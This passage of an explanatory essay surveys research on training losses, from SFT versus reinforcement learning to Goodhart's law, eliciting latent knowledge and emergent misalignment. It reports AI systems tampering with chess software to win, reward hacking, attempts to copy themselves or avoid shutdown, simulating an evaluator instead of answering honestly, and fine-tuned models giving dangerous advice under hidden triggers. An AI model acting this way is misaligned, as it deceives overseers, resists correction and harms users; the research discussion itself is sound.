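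The multiplier also exaggerates how strongly SFT favours unlikely tokens. A language model gives each token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Log loss raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so the unlikely token's score rises about twice as much, not 50 times as much. Under dynamic fine-tuning the factor is p(1 − p), or 0.25 and 0.0099, so the unlikely token's score rises about a twenty-fifth as much.

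This makes it hard for a model to learn anything to which it assigns a low probability. On a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues recommend ordinary SFT for teaching new facts.

Dynamic fine-tuning also loses log loss's incentive for accurate probabilities. If 60% of the example solutions continue one way and 40% another, log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 60% and 40%. Dynamic fine-tuning in effect maximises the average probability of the example's next token, so it pushes the more common continuation towards 100%. Wu and colleagues found that it drove many token probabilities towards the extremes. The tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

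### Instructions that never changed

Later studies kept the ordinary log loss and changed the examples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In training, the model answered "up", "down", "left" or "right". In one test, the prompt included an instruction to answer 1 for up, 2 for down and so on. After SFT, the language model Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none with the numbered moves.

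To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a version of the test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the old words. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but ignored the instruction to use numbers. Early in training it had mostly followed new instructions, but it lost this ability as SFT went on. Every training example had the same instruction, so ignoring it did not raise the loss.

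Lin and colleagues then replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each training example and explained in the prompt what each word meant. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harder puzzles have a bigger grid and two boxes, and the new card values are those used by Chu and colleagues.

| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Numbered moves | Harder puzzles | New card values | Five cards |
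|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts almost solved the problem of renamed moves but did not help with the new card values. Counting kings as 13 changes the instruction and also requires arithmetic with numbers that never occurred in training. Worked reasoning helped with that arithmetic.

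The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and wrong answers were removed. SFT was therefore copying what reinforcement learning had already found. The reinforcement learning baseline also looks weak in places. With a Llama model, it solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles, although it beat the best SFT on five-card puzzles, by 37% to 23%. Lin and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report by its average score on these same tests, which developers facing an unknown shift could not do.

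### Longer training, better examples and larger models

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models mainly on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Their standard data set had about 20,000 problems with long worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and a program had checked the final answers. One variant removed the exploratory reasoning from each solution and kept only the final write-up. Another used short human solutions to the same problems, some with missing steps. A third replaced the problems with Countdown, a simple arithmetic game that requires trial and error.

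The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. Every run had 640 weight updates, although the number of examples per update varied.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 long solutions, one pass | 92.9% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 long solutions, eight passes | 94.9% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
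| 20,000 long solutions, eight passes | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Final write-ups only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long solutions | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, which looks like the failure that Chu and colleagues reported. It was better at everything in the table after eight passes. Scores on unfamiliar subjects often fell early in training and then recovered, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. However, training for 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased made performance worse on most tests.

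The Countdown result suggests that habits such as checking a step and backtracking can transfer from one subject to another, since the game involves almost no mathematical knowledge. Larger models benefited more. Training on the same 20,000 solutions brought broad gains to the 14-billion-parameter model, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write long answers without becoming much more accurate. Training on long solutions also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

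The short human solutions came from a later version of NuminaMath, the collection Wu and colleagues had used. Poor examples may therefore explain why ordinary SFT did so badly in their experiments. Dynamic fine-tuning may have done better partly because it gives little weight to steps to which the model assigns low probability, some of which may have been bad.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning, using the same questions and the same number of weight updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on other abilities were mixed. However, the two methods used different amounts of computation, and SFT had the advantage of learning from a larger model's solutions.

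### Matching the data

The closest match so far is *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions and tested it on 12 sets of questions on other topics, including science, planning and Chinese exams. Its average score rose from 33.8 before training to 43.8 after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each question, whereas SFT usually uses one correct answer. Hou and colleagues therefore compared SFT on one answer per question with SFT on about 138,000 answers, the same number as in reinforcement learning. The answers came from the larger model Qwen3-14B, from the model trained with reinforcement learning, or from both.

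| Source of the SFT answers | One answer per question | Matched number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Reinforcement-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% reinforcement-trained, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With the best mixture, SFT scored 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, so the two are effectively level. Hou and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so the standard errors don't include variation between random seeds. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, SFT with the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

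About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, but including them helped, possibly because most of them contained correct intermediate steps. With the same amount of computation, using the full set of answers worked better than repeating a smaller set. Ren and colleagues' finding that 2,500 solutions seen eight times beat 20,000 seen once seems to conflict with this, but they changed the number of questions, while Hou and colleagues changed the number of answers to each question.

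Hou and colleagues suggest that training on more answers per question helps because the answers include rarer methods of solution. They used a language model to label the methods and found 138, such as arguments from symmetry or parity. One answer per question from the reinforcement-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and eight covered 132. After fine-tuning on answers that excluded the rare methods, the model used those methods successfully 40 times on one test, compared with 108 times after fine-tuning on the full range.

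They also prove a version of this for a very simple transformer. Log loss trains the model to use each method as often as it appears in the examples, so the model learns rare methods weakly and can fail on new problems that require them. Rewarding any correct answer favours no method, and in the proof the model learns them all equally. The choice of loss therefore matters in this model, but examples that cover all the methods well can remove the difference.

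Some of the measured generalisation may come from learning to present answers clearly rather than learning to reason about new subjects. Nearly four-fifths of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from three of the 12 tests. On one of them, which has ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2%, slightly worse than guessing, and some versions trained by SFT scored about 1%. Scores that low suggest that the grading program often could not find an answer in the model's output.

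### Separating the loss from the data

Hou and colleagues' results do not show that SFT could have done as well without reinforcement learning. With answers from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT was 7.1 points behind, even with the number of answers matched. The best results required answers from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. Training with log loss could pass on the ability to generalise that reinforcement learning had given that model.

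The two methods also trained on different answers, although the quantity was matched. During reinforcement learning, the answers come from a model that is still improving, so the examples at each stage suit the model at that point. SFT used answers from the finished model throughout.

Reinforcement learning also selects its own data. Ren, Lin and Hou and their colleagues all used a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one the weight

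A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on training. Reinforcement learning therefore concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) says this selection explains part of reinforcement learning's advantage in models that handle images, and proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap. Hou and colleagues similarly found that leaving out questions never solved during reinforcement learning improved SFT's results on other subjects, although it left fewer examples.

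The same formula gives another reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' explanation. If four of eight answers are right, each correct answer has a weight of 1, but if only one is right, its weight is about 2.6. GRPO therefore also gives extra weight to unlikely successes, though less than SFT does, and it still generalises well in these experiments.

Dynamic fine-tuning is the clearest case in which a new loss improved results on the same data. But the largest changes came from the data, such as the rise from 0% to 89% on renamed moves with log loss throughout. An experiment that gave SFT and reinforcement learning the same answers at every stage of training would better separate the effects of the loss and the data, but none of these studies included one.

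### Right on average and right every time

All these comparisons report average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measured how consistently 18 recent models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, which differ in details such as names or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

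If a model is right c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. With six correct answers this is 1, but with five it is only 5/15, or one third. The score for a group multiplies the values for its four questions, so one mistake in 24 tries cuts it to a third.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times on all four variants |
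|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. If Astra made independent mistakes 2.2% of the time, it would manage this only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it made most of its mistakes on a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Asking Astra the same question again would therefore rarely reveal a mistake.

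Asking a slightly different question often reveals a failure that the original question missed. Among the 12 best models, most of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models answered that variant wrong 78 times out of 108, and the other three a total of 11 times out of 324. Someone who tested only those three would have found the models fairly reliable.

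The single-try score therefore supports trusting a model on average, while the group score is closer to a worst-case measure. The group score still doesn't bound the worst case, because it covers only four variants and a model could fail on a fifth. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, but they did not answer the variants, so there is no human score for consistency.

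It is unclear how many of these questions lie outside the models' training distributions. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with an altered condition. The Sokoban model made a similar error when it kept answering "up" after the prompt had told it to use numbers. These models had reinforcement learning as well as supervised training, so the test can't show that log loss causes the inconsistency, only that adding reward training has not removed it.

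## When the loss stands in for human intentions

Developers often train models to give helpful, honest or harmless answers, but nobody has a yes-or-no test for these qualities, as there is for whether a picture shows a dog or four cards make 24. The loss instead measures something related to what people want, such as agreement with example answers or with raters' scores. The model's judgement about people's wishes has to generalise to unfamiliar inputs, and that judgement can be wrong even when the loss is very low.

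### No perfect loss at any level

Suppose a company trains a model on customers' ratings of its answers. Good answers usually earn high ratings, but so does flattery. The company could train a second model to infer from the ratings which answers were really good. That model also needs a loss, and choosing one requires an assumption about how much flattery inflates a rating. If the assumption is wrong, the second model's loss will also fail to match what the company wants.

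Abram Demski argues in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) that nobody has a perfect loss at any level, whether for the task itself, for learning what people value, or for learning how to learn it. People who write down a loss usually mean it to point roughly towards good outcomes, but the formula gives every outcome an exact score. Strong optimisation then amplifies any errors in those scores.

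Demski proposes a system that learns at all these levels at once and treats no feedback as final. It would have to meet several requirements:

- People can give uncertain feedback, for example by marking an answer as probably good.
- The system can reinterpret old feedback, for example after it learns that customers who have just had a refund rate everything highly.
- Lessons from one level carry over to the others, because people can comment directly on only a few levels.
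- People can object to a way of reasoning without showing that it leads to a bad result. They can also object to the part of the system that handles objections.

Demski's main example is language. People learn English without a complete list of its rules or a teacher who is always right. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and a colleague who signs as Jérémy reviewed the research agenda in 2021 and found the example awkward, because language has no single correct use to learn. Journalists and novelists, for instance, have different standards for factual accuracy.

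The proposal lacks a rule for updating beliefs. Each hypothesis makes claims about the world and about which hypotheses deserve trust, possibly including itself. If hypothesis A implies that hypothesis B is untrustworthy, evidence for A should also lower B's weight, which in turn affects any hypotheses that B implies are untrustworthy. Demski says this seems to violate Bayes' rule and that it is unclear how it should work. One reader thought a couple of people could probably solve the problem in a few years of part-time work. Demski agreed that it need not take years, but expected that the hard part would be meeting all the requirements together.

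The reviewers consider three ways to stop the regress. A system could learn to translate what people say into what they mean, but it would need trustworthy feedback about the translations. It could apply one principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, at every level, but something must still check how it applies the principle. Or one level could accept feedback about itself. This ends the regress, but the result depends heavily on the initial assumptions, and two such systems might draw different conclusions from the same feedback.

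Such a system would still have a fixed updating rule that its designers wrote, much as Gershman's self-chosen goals came from a fixed formula. A fixed loss also doesn't prevent a model from learning to interpret feedback sensibly. A language model trained on log loss learns that "can you pass the salt?" is a request, although the loss has no term for requests. Demski's argument is therefore stronger against treating a low loss as proof of good values than against using a fixed loss in training.

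### The objective satisfaction assumption

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, start with a simpler problem. People often talk as if training produced a model that does what its objective specifies. Maier and colleagues call this the objective satisfaction assumption. Stated exactly, it requires the trained model to have the lowest expected loss of any possible function, in the situations it will meet in use. They split the shortfall into three errors:

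Loss of the trained model − lowest possible loss = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Take a spam filter whose loss is its error rate on the email it will receive in use. The numbers here are made up.

| Filter | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Best possible filter | 2% |
| Best filter the network could represent | 3% |
| Filter with the lowest loss on the training examples | 5% |
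| Filter that training returned | 6% |

The approximation error is 1 point, because the network can't represent the best filter. The estimation error is 2 points, because the training examples differ from the email the filter is used on. This error includes the effects of both distribution shift and an ordinary small sample. The optimisation error is 1 point, because training stopped before it found the lowest training loss.

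The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be. Stopping training early often prevents overfitting, so the returned filter might have an error rate of 4.5%, which would make the optimisation error −0.5 points. This mistake barely affects their conclusion, because the total still can't be negative and will almost never be exactly zero.

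The assumption is therefore false, but it is also extremely strict. A filter violates it by making just one more mistake in a billion messages than the best possible filter. A violation therefore doesn't show that a system falls far short of the best possible one, or that its remaining mistakes are dangerous.

A model that satisfied its objective perfectly could still fail its developers, because the objective only approximates what they intend. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for hitting checkpoints learned to circle and hit them endlessly instead of finishing the race. More recently, reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess engine and often tampered with the game's software after concluding that they couldn't win legally.

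### Goodhart's law in numbers

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Yudkowsky's concern about rare errors in a learned scoring function is a case of this. A small example shows when such errors start to outweigh the benefits of searching.

Suppose a model scores business plans and carries out the one with the highest score. For 9,999 plans in 10,000, the score equals the plan's true value, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other plan involves faking the sales figures and scores 20, but its true value is −100.

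The table shows what happens as the model compares more plans before choosing.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a fraudulent plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.9 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 16.3 | −59.5 |

At first, comparing more plans raises both the score and the value. The value peaks at 9.3, when the model compares about 30 plans, and then falls while the score keeps rising. Calculating that turning point requires knowing how common fraudulent plans are and how much harm they do.

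Maier and colleagues describe the general case with a proxy M, the true goal G and the discrepancy ξ = M − G. They draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about how G behaves among the options that score highest on M. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme values of ξ, choosing a high M still tends to give a high G. If extreme values of ξ are more common, further optimisation can become useless or harmful, and in the worst case the expected value of G falls without limit.

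### Whether strong optimisation fails by default

Maier and colleagues conclude from this that harmful over-optimisation is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They argue that a formula for human preferences leaves many things out, so the discrepancy can grow in many ways. Since nobody can locate the turning point beforehand, they want a limit on how far developers optimise these systems, and they expect an eventual loss of control without one.

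The first step is weaker than it looks, because not knowing how common extreme discrepancies are doesn't mean they are common. Suppose the proxy misjudged nearly every plan, but never by more than 1 point. The chosen plan would then be worth at most 2 points less than the best one available, however many plans the model compared. The theorems also cover only particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge.

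The size of the discrepancy can also depend on an arbitrary choice. If the fraudulent plan scored 2,000 instead of 20, the model would make the same choices and the average true values would stay the same, but the discrepancy would grow from 120 to 2,100. Maier and colleagues note that developers can replace an objective with any other that ranks models in the same order. We can therefore learn little from the thickness of ξ's tail unless the proxy and the goal share a meaningful scale.

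How directly the table applies also depends on what the model optimises. A model that fully optimised log loss on human text would be a perfect predictor of that text, so it would reproduce people's mistakes but wouldn't search for outputs that fool a scorer. The table applies more directly to reinforcement learning against a learned reward, or to a system that searches for highly rated plans.

If nobody can locate the turning point, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit on the search lies below it. The strictest limit, considering only one plan, also gives up almost half the achievable value. Checking can work better than limiting the search. If a reviewer looked at each chosen plan and caught 99% of the fraudulent ones, the average value with 10,000 plans would be 8.9 instead of −59.5. Checking fails if the plans that score best are also the ones that fool the reviewer, or if one bad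 plan can do irreparable harm, a possibility that Christiano's low-stakes assumption excludes.

Predicting a loss of control requires another premise, that capable systems will tend to pursue sub-goals such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any final goal. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or avoid shutdown. They also cite philosophers who dispute that this tendency is inevitable. Their argument justifies caution about optimising hard for an unchecked proxy, but it doesn't establish that disaster is the default outcome.

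### Loss as a chisel

Maier and colleagues treat any gap between the loss and the trained model as a defect. Alex Turner had already rejected this view in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). In Turner's account, a loss shapes a network as a chisel shapes a statue, and it doesn't have to resemble the result.

For example, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. The trainer rewards this step because it makes the next one easier to learn, not because lifted paws are the goal. A reward based directly on the real goal might work less well.

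Turner thinks a model that cared only about its objective would be more dangerous. Unlike a model that wants diamonds, a model that wants high scores from a diamond-grader looks for plans that score well, whether or not they produce diamonds. Turner is 95% confident that any grader of real-world plans will give some plans high scores for the wrong reasons, and a superintelligent search could find them.

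Turner cites people as evidence that good values can develop without a perfect objective. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising the reward signals in his brain. By contrast, one patient who could stimulate her own brain with an electrode did seek something like maximum reward, and neglected her family and hygiene as a result.

This answers the claim that developers must write down human values before they can train a model to have them. But developers must still predict which values a given loss will produce, and Turner calls this the main difficulty in alignment. The human example depends on brains and upbringings that AI systems don't share. Developers also need to know whether bad behaviour raises the loss, because training has no direct tendency to remove behaviour that doesn't raise it.

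Turner reports that the researcher Rohin Shah compares the two descriptions of training to Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Saying that training produces a model with a low loss is a convenient approximation, while following the individual weight changes is more accurate but harder to reason with.

### The truth or the labeller's answer

The loss often can't determine whether a model learns to report the truth or to predict what its labeller would say. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right.

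Two models could fit these labels perfectly. One predicts whether the code works, and the other predicts whether the engineer would think it works. They give the same answers throughout training, so any loss computed from answers and labels is the same for both, and more labels of the same kind won't distinguish them. They differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the first model labels incorrect and the second labels correct.

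Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any of the models that are equally capable on the training distributions. The trained model may then simulate the evaluator instead of being honest.

A second theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. If the engineer always overlooks one kind of flaw, and 2% of the training examples have it, the truthful model's answers differ from 2% of the labels while the simulator's match all of them, so the simulator has a lower loss. Random mistakes don't give the simulator this advantage, because no model can predict them.

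The first theorem assumes that the training method favours neither model, but real training methods have inductive biases that may favour either one. The truthful model could be simpler, since a simulator has to model the engineer as well as the code. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people believe, so it may already have most of what a simulator needs. The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is.

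Friedl and colleagues make several other assumptions:

- The model and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- The model is never mistaken about what it observes.
- An honest answer is the one the model considers most probable, so the model doesn't have to report how confident it is.
- The evaluator understands how the world works and lacks only information.
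- For the theorem about predictable mistakes, the model's answers affect nothing except its own score. Answers that people act on would break this condition.

Dropping the first assumption would probably make honesty harder, because developers would then have to define an honest answer for a model that divides up the world differently. Indifference is the more promising assumption to drop. Developers could study which solutions training favours, or use methods that look inside the network, since the impossibility result applies to training that depends only on behaviour.

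They could also plant subtle flaws in working code and label it from their own records. Training on those labels would penalize a model that simulates the engineer, but not one that simulates somebody who has read the records, so the same ambiguity would remain for any flaw that nobody planted.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In late 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when the labels are often wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small model stood in for human supervisors and a much larger one for a future AI system. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned the large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

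Gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (large model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even when they differed from the weaker model's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. The extra term helps only if the stronger model's predictions are mostly right. The same is true of the entropy loss used to adapt image classifiers.

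Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where students trained with ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. Of the tasks Burns and colleagues tried, this one is the closest to learning what people want. They also warned that their set-up may be too easy. The large models may have seen similar tasks in human text during pretraining, and human mistakes might be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

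Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a result about when the student must improve on its teacher. Write t for the truth, w for the teacher's labels and s for the student's answers. Then, on average over the inputs,

(s − t)² ≤ (w − t)² − (s − w)²

The student's mean squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the mean squared difference between their predictions. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the difference is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. This assumes that the truth is among the functions the student can learn, that any weighted average of two such functions is too, and that the student fits the teacher's labels as closely as it can. The student is then the learnable function closest to the labels, so moving from the student towards the truth can't reduce the distance to the labels. The angle at the student between the labels and the truth is therefore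 at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

If the student can reproduce all its teacher's mistakes, like the simulator in the code example, it fits the labels exactly. Its disagreement with the teacher is then zero, and so is the guaranteed improvement. The improvement comes from limits on what the student can learn, or from stopping training before it fits every mistake, so a student with a lower training loss could be worse.

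Other follow-ups gave mixed results. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that language models fine-tuned on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models fine-tuned on hard questions. This suggests that training often finds the truthful solution when the pretrained model already has the knowledge. But Yang and colleagues (2024) gave student models conflicting aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that some behaved well on cases within the weak teacher's knowledge but badly on cases outside it. The problem grew with the difference in ability between student and teacher.

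### Narrow training, broad misconduct

A model can also learn values from its training data that nobody intended to teach. In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. They then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would wish for. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

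The insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment. In the original tests, fine-tuning on the same answers produced none when users said in their requests that the code was for teaching. The loss function and target outputs were the same, and only the inputs differed.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a method. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, left the answers unchanged and removed the instruction after training. This almost eliminated broad misalignment in models trained on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code. One of the datasets contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

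A simpler experiment shows how selective the method is. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. An instruction about capital letters had the opposite effect.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. This fits log loss, which pushes less towards a token that is already probable. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 10% to 90%, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Similar-looking instructions that didn't describe the habit had no such effect.

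In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues give a rough mathematical model that also implies developers should choose an instruction that already brings out as much of the bad trait as the training signal would reward, but as little as possible of the good one. That leaves only the good trait to be learned in training.

These experiments support Turner's view that a loss shapes a model without describing what the model will become. They also show how much the result can depend on a sentence developers might consider unimportant.

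### Explanations for the spread

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) suggests that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training, whereas a common explanation is that the model takes on a general "evil persona". In a test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model fine-tuned on insecure code assigned about the same probability to a harmful answer as the version that had never had safety training. The safety-trained version assigned it a much lower probability.

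Giordani also compared the weight changes that identical code produced under ordinary and educational requests and found they were often unrelated or opposed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, the subtraction alone would tend to make the two groups of gradients point in opposite directions.

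Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, treat the effect as ordinary generalisation from the training data. They took 822 requests that people had made to chatbots and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each one was from the average training example. They then had another model score how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Requests closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking), compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning.

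Predicting the answer to a single request is harder than this correlation suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 requests at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the result from the network layer with the best correlation.

Data written as code produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than data with the same content written as conversation. The internal changes also varied with the training data. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction of activity most associated with its own misalignment cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

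Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation because an instruction to act evil produced no consistent link between harm and distance. The correlation averaged −0.08 across four models but ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. In one model, Olmo, the instruction and the fine-tuning gave nearly the same correlation. The comparison is evidence against a single persona explaining every case, but it doesn't rule out that some models adopt one.

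### Values that depend on the setting

On a hopeful reading, these experiments show that values carry over to new situations better than people feared. A student model can outperform its teacher, and a model seems to connect honest code with honest conduct elsewhere. If a few thousand bad examples can affect behaviour so widely, good ones might too, and developers wouldn't have to anticipate every situation. The other reading is that values carry over unpredictably, so good behaviour on one set of questions is weak evidence of good behaviour on the next.

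Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for the second reading in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. Then they asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python text, a format that resembled the training examples.

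| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the mixture. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the message mentioned a fishing trip.

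Further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good conduct didn't fully remove the effect of training on insecure code. After inoculation, some prompts still triggered misalignment, including instructions that looked like the training instruction but meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues still consider these methods useful, because they often eliminate misalignment in ordinary settings and reduce it in others. But a developer who tested only ordinary questions would have judged these models safe.

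Even apparent cures for misalignment can depend on surface features. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Li and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they added a random token or two to the end of a question, which hardly changed its meaning. On average, the harm scores for different versions of the same question spanned 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Distance from the training data had been a good predictor across different questions, but it predicted almost none of this variation. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own harm scores did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but developers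 can calculate it only after training the model and scoring its answers to hundreds of other questions.
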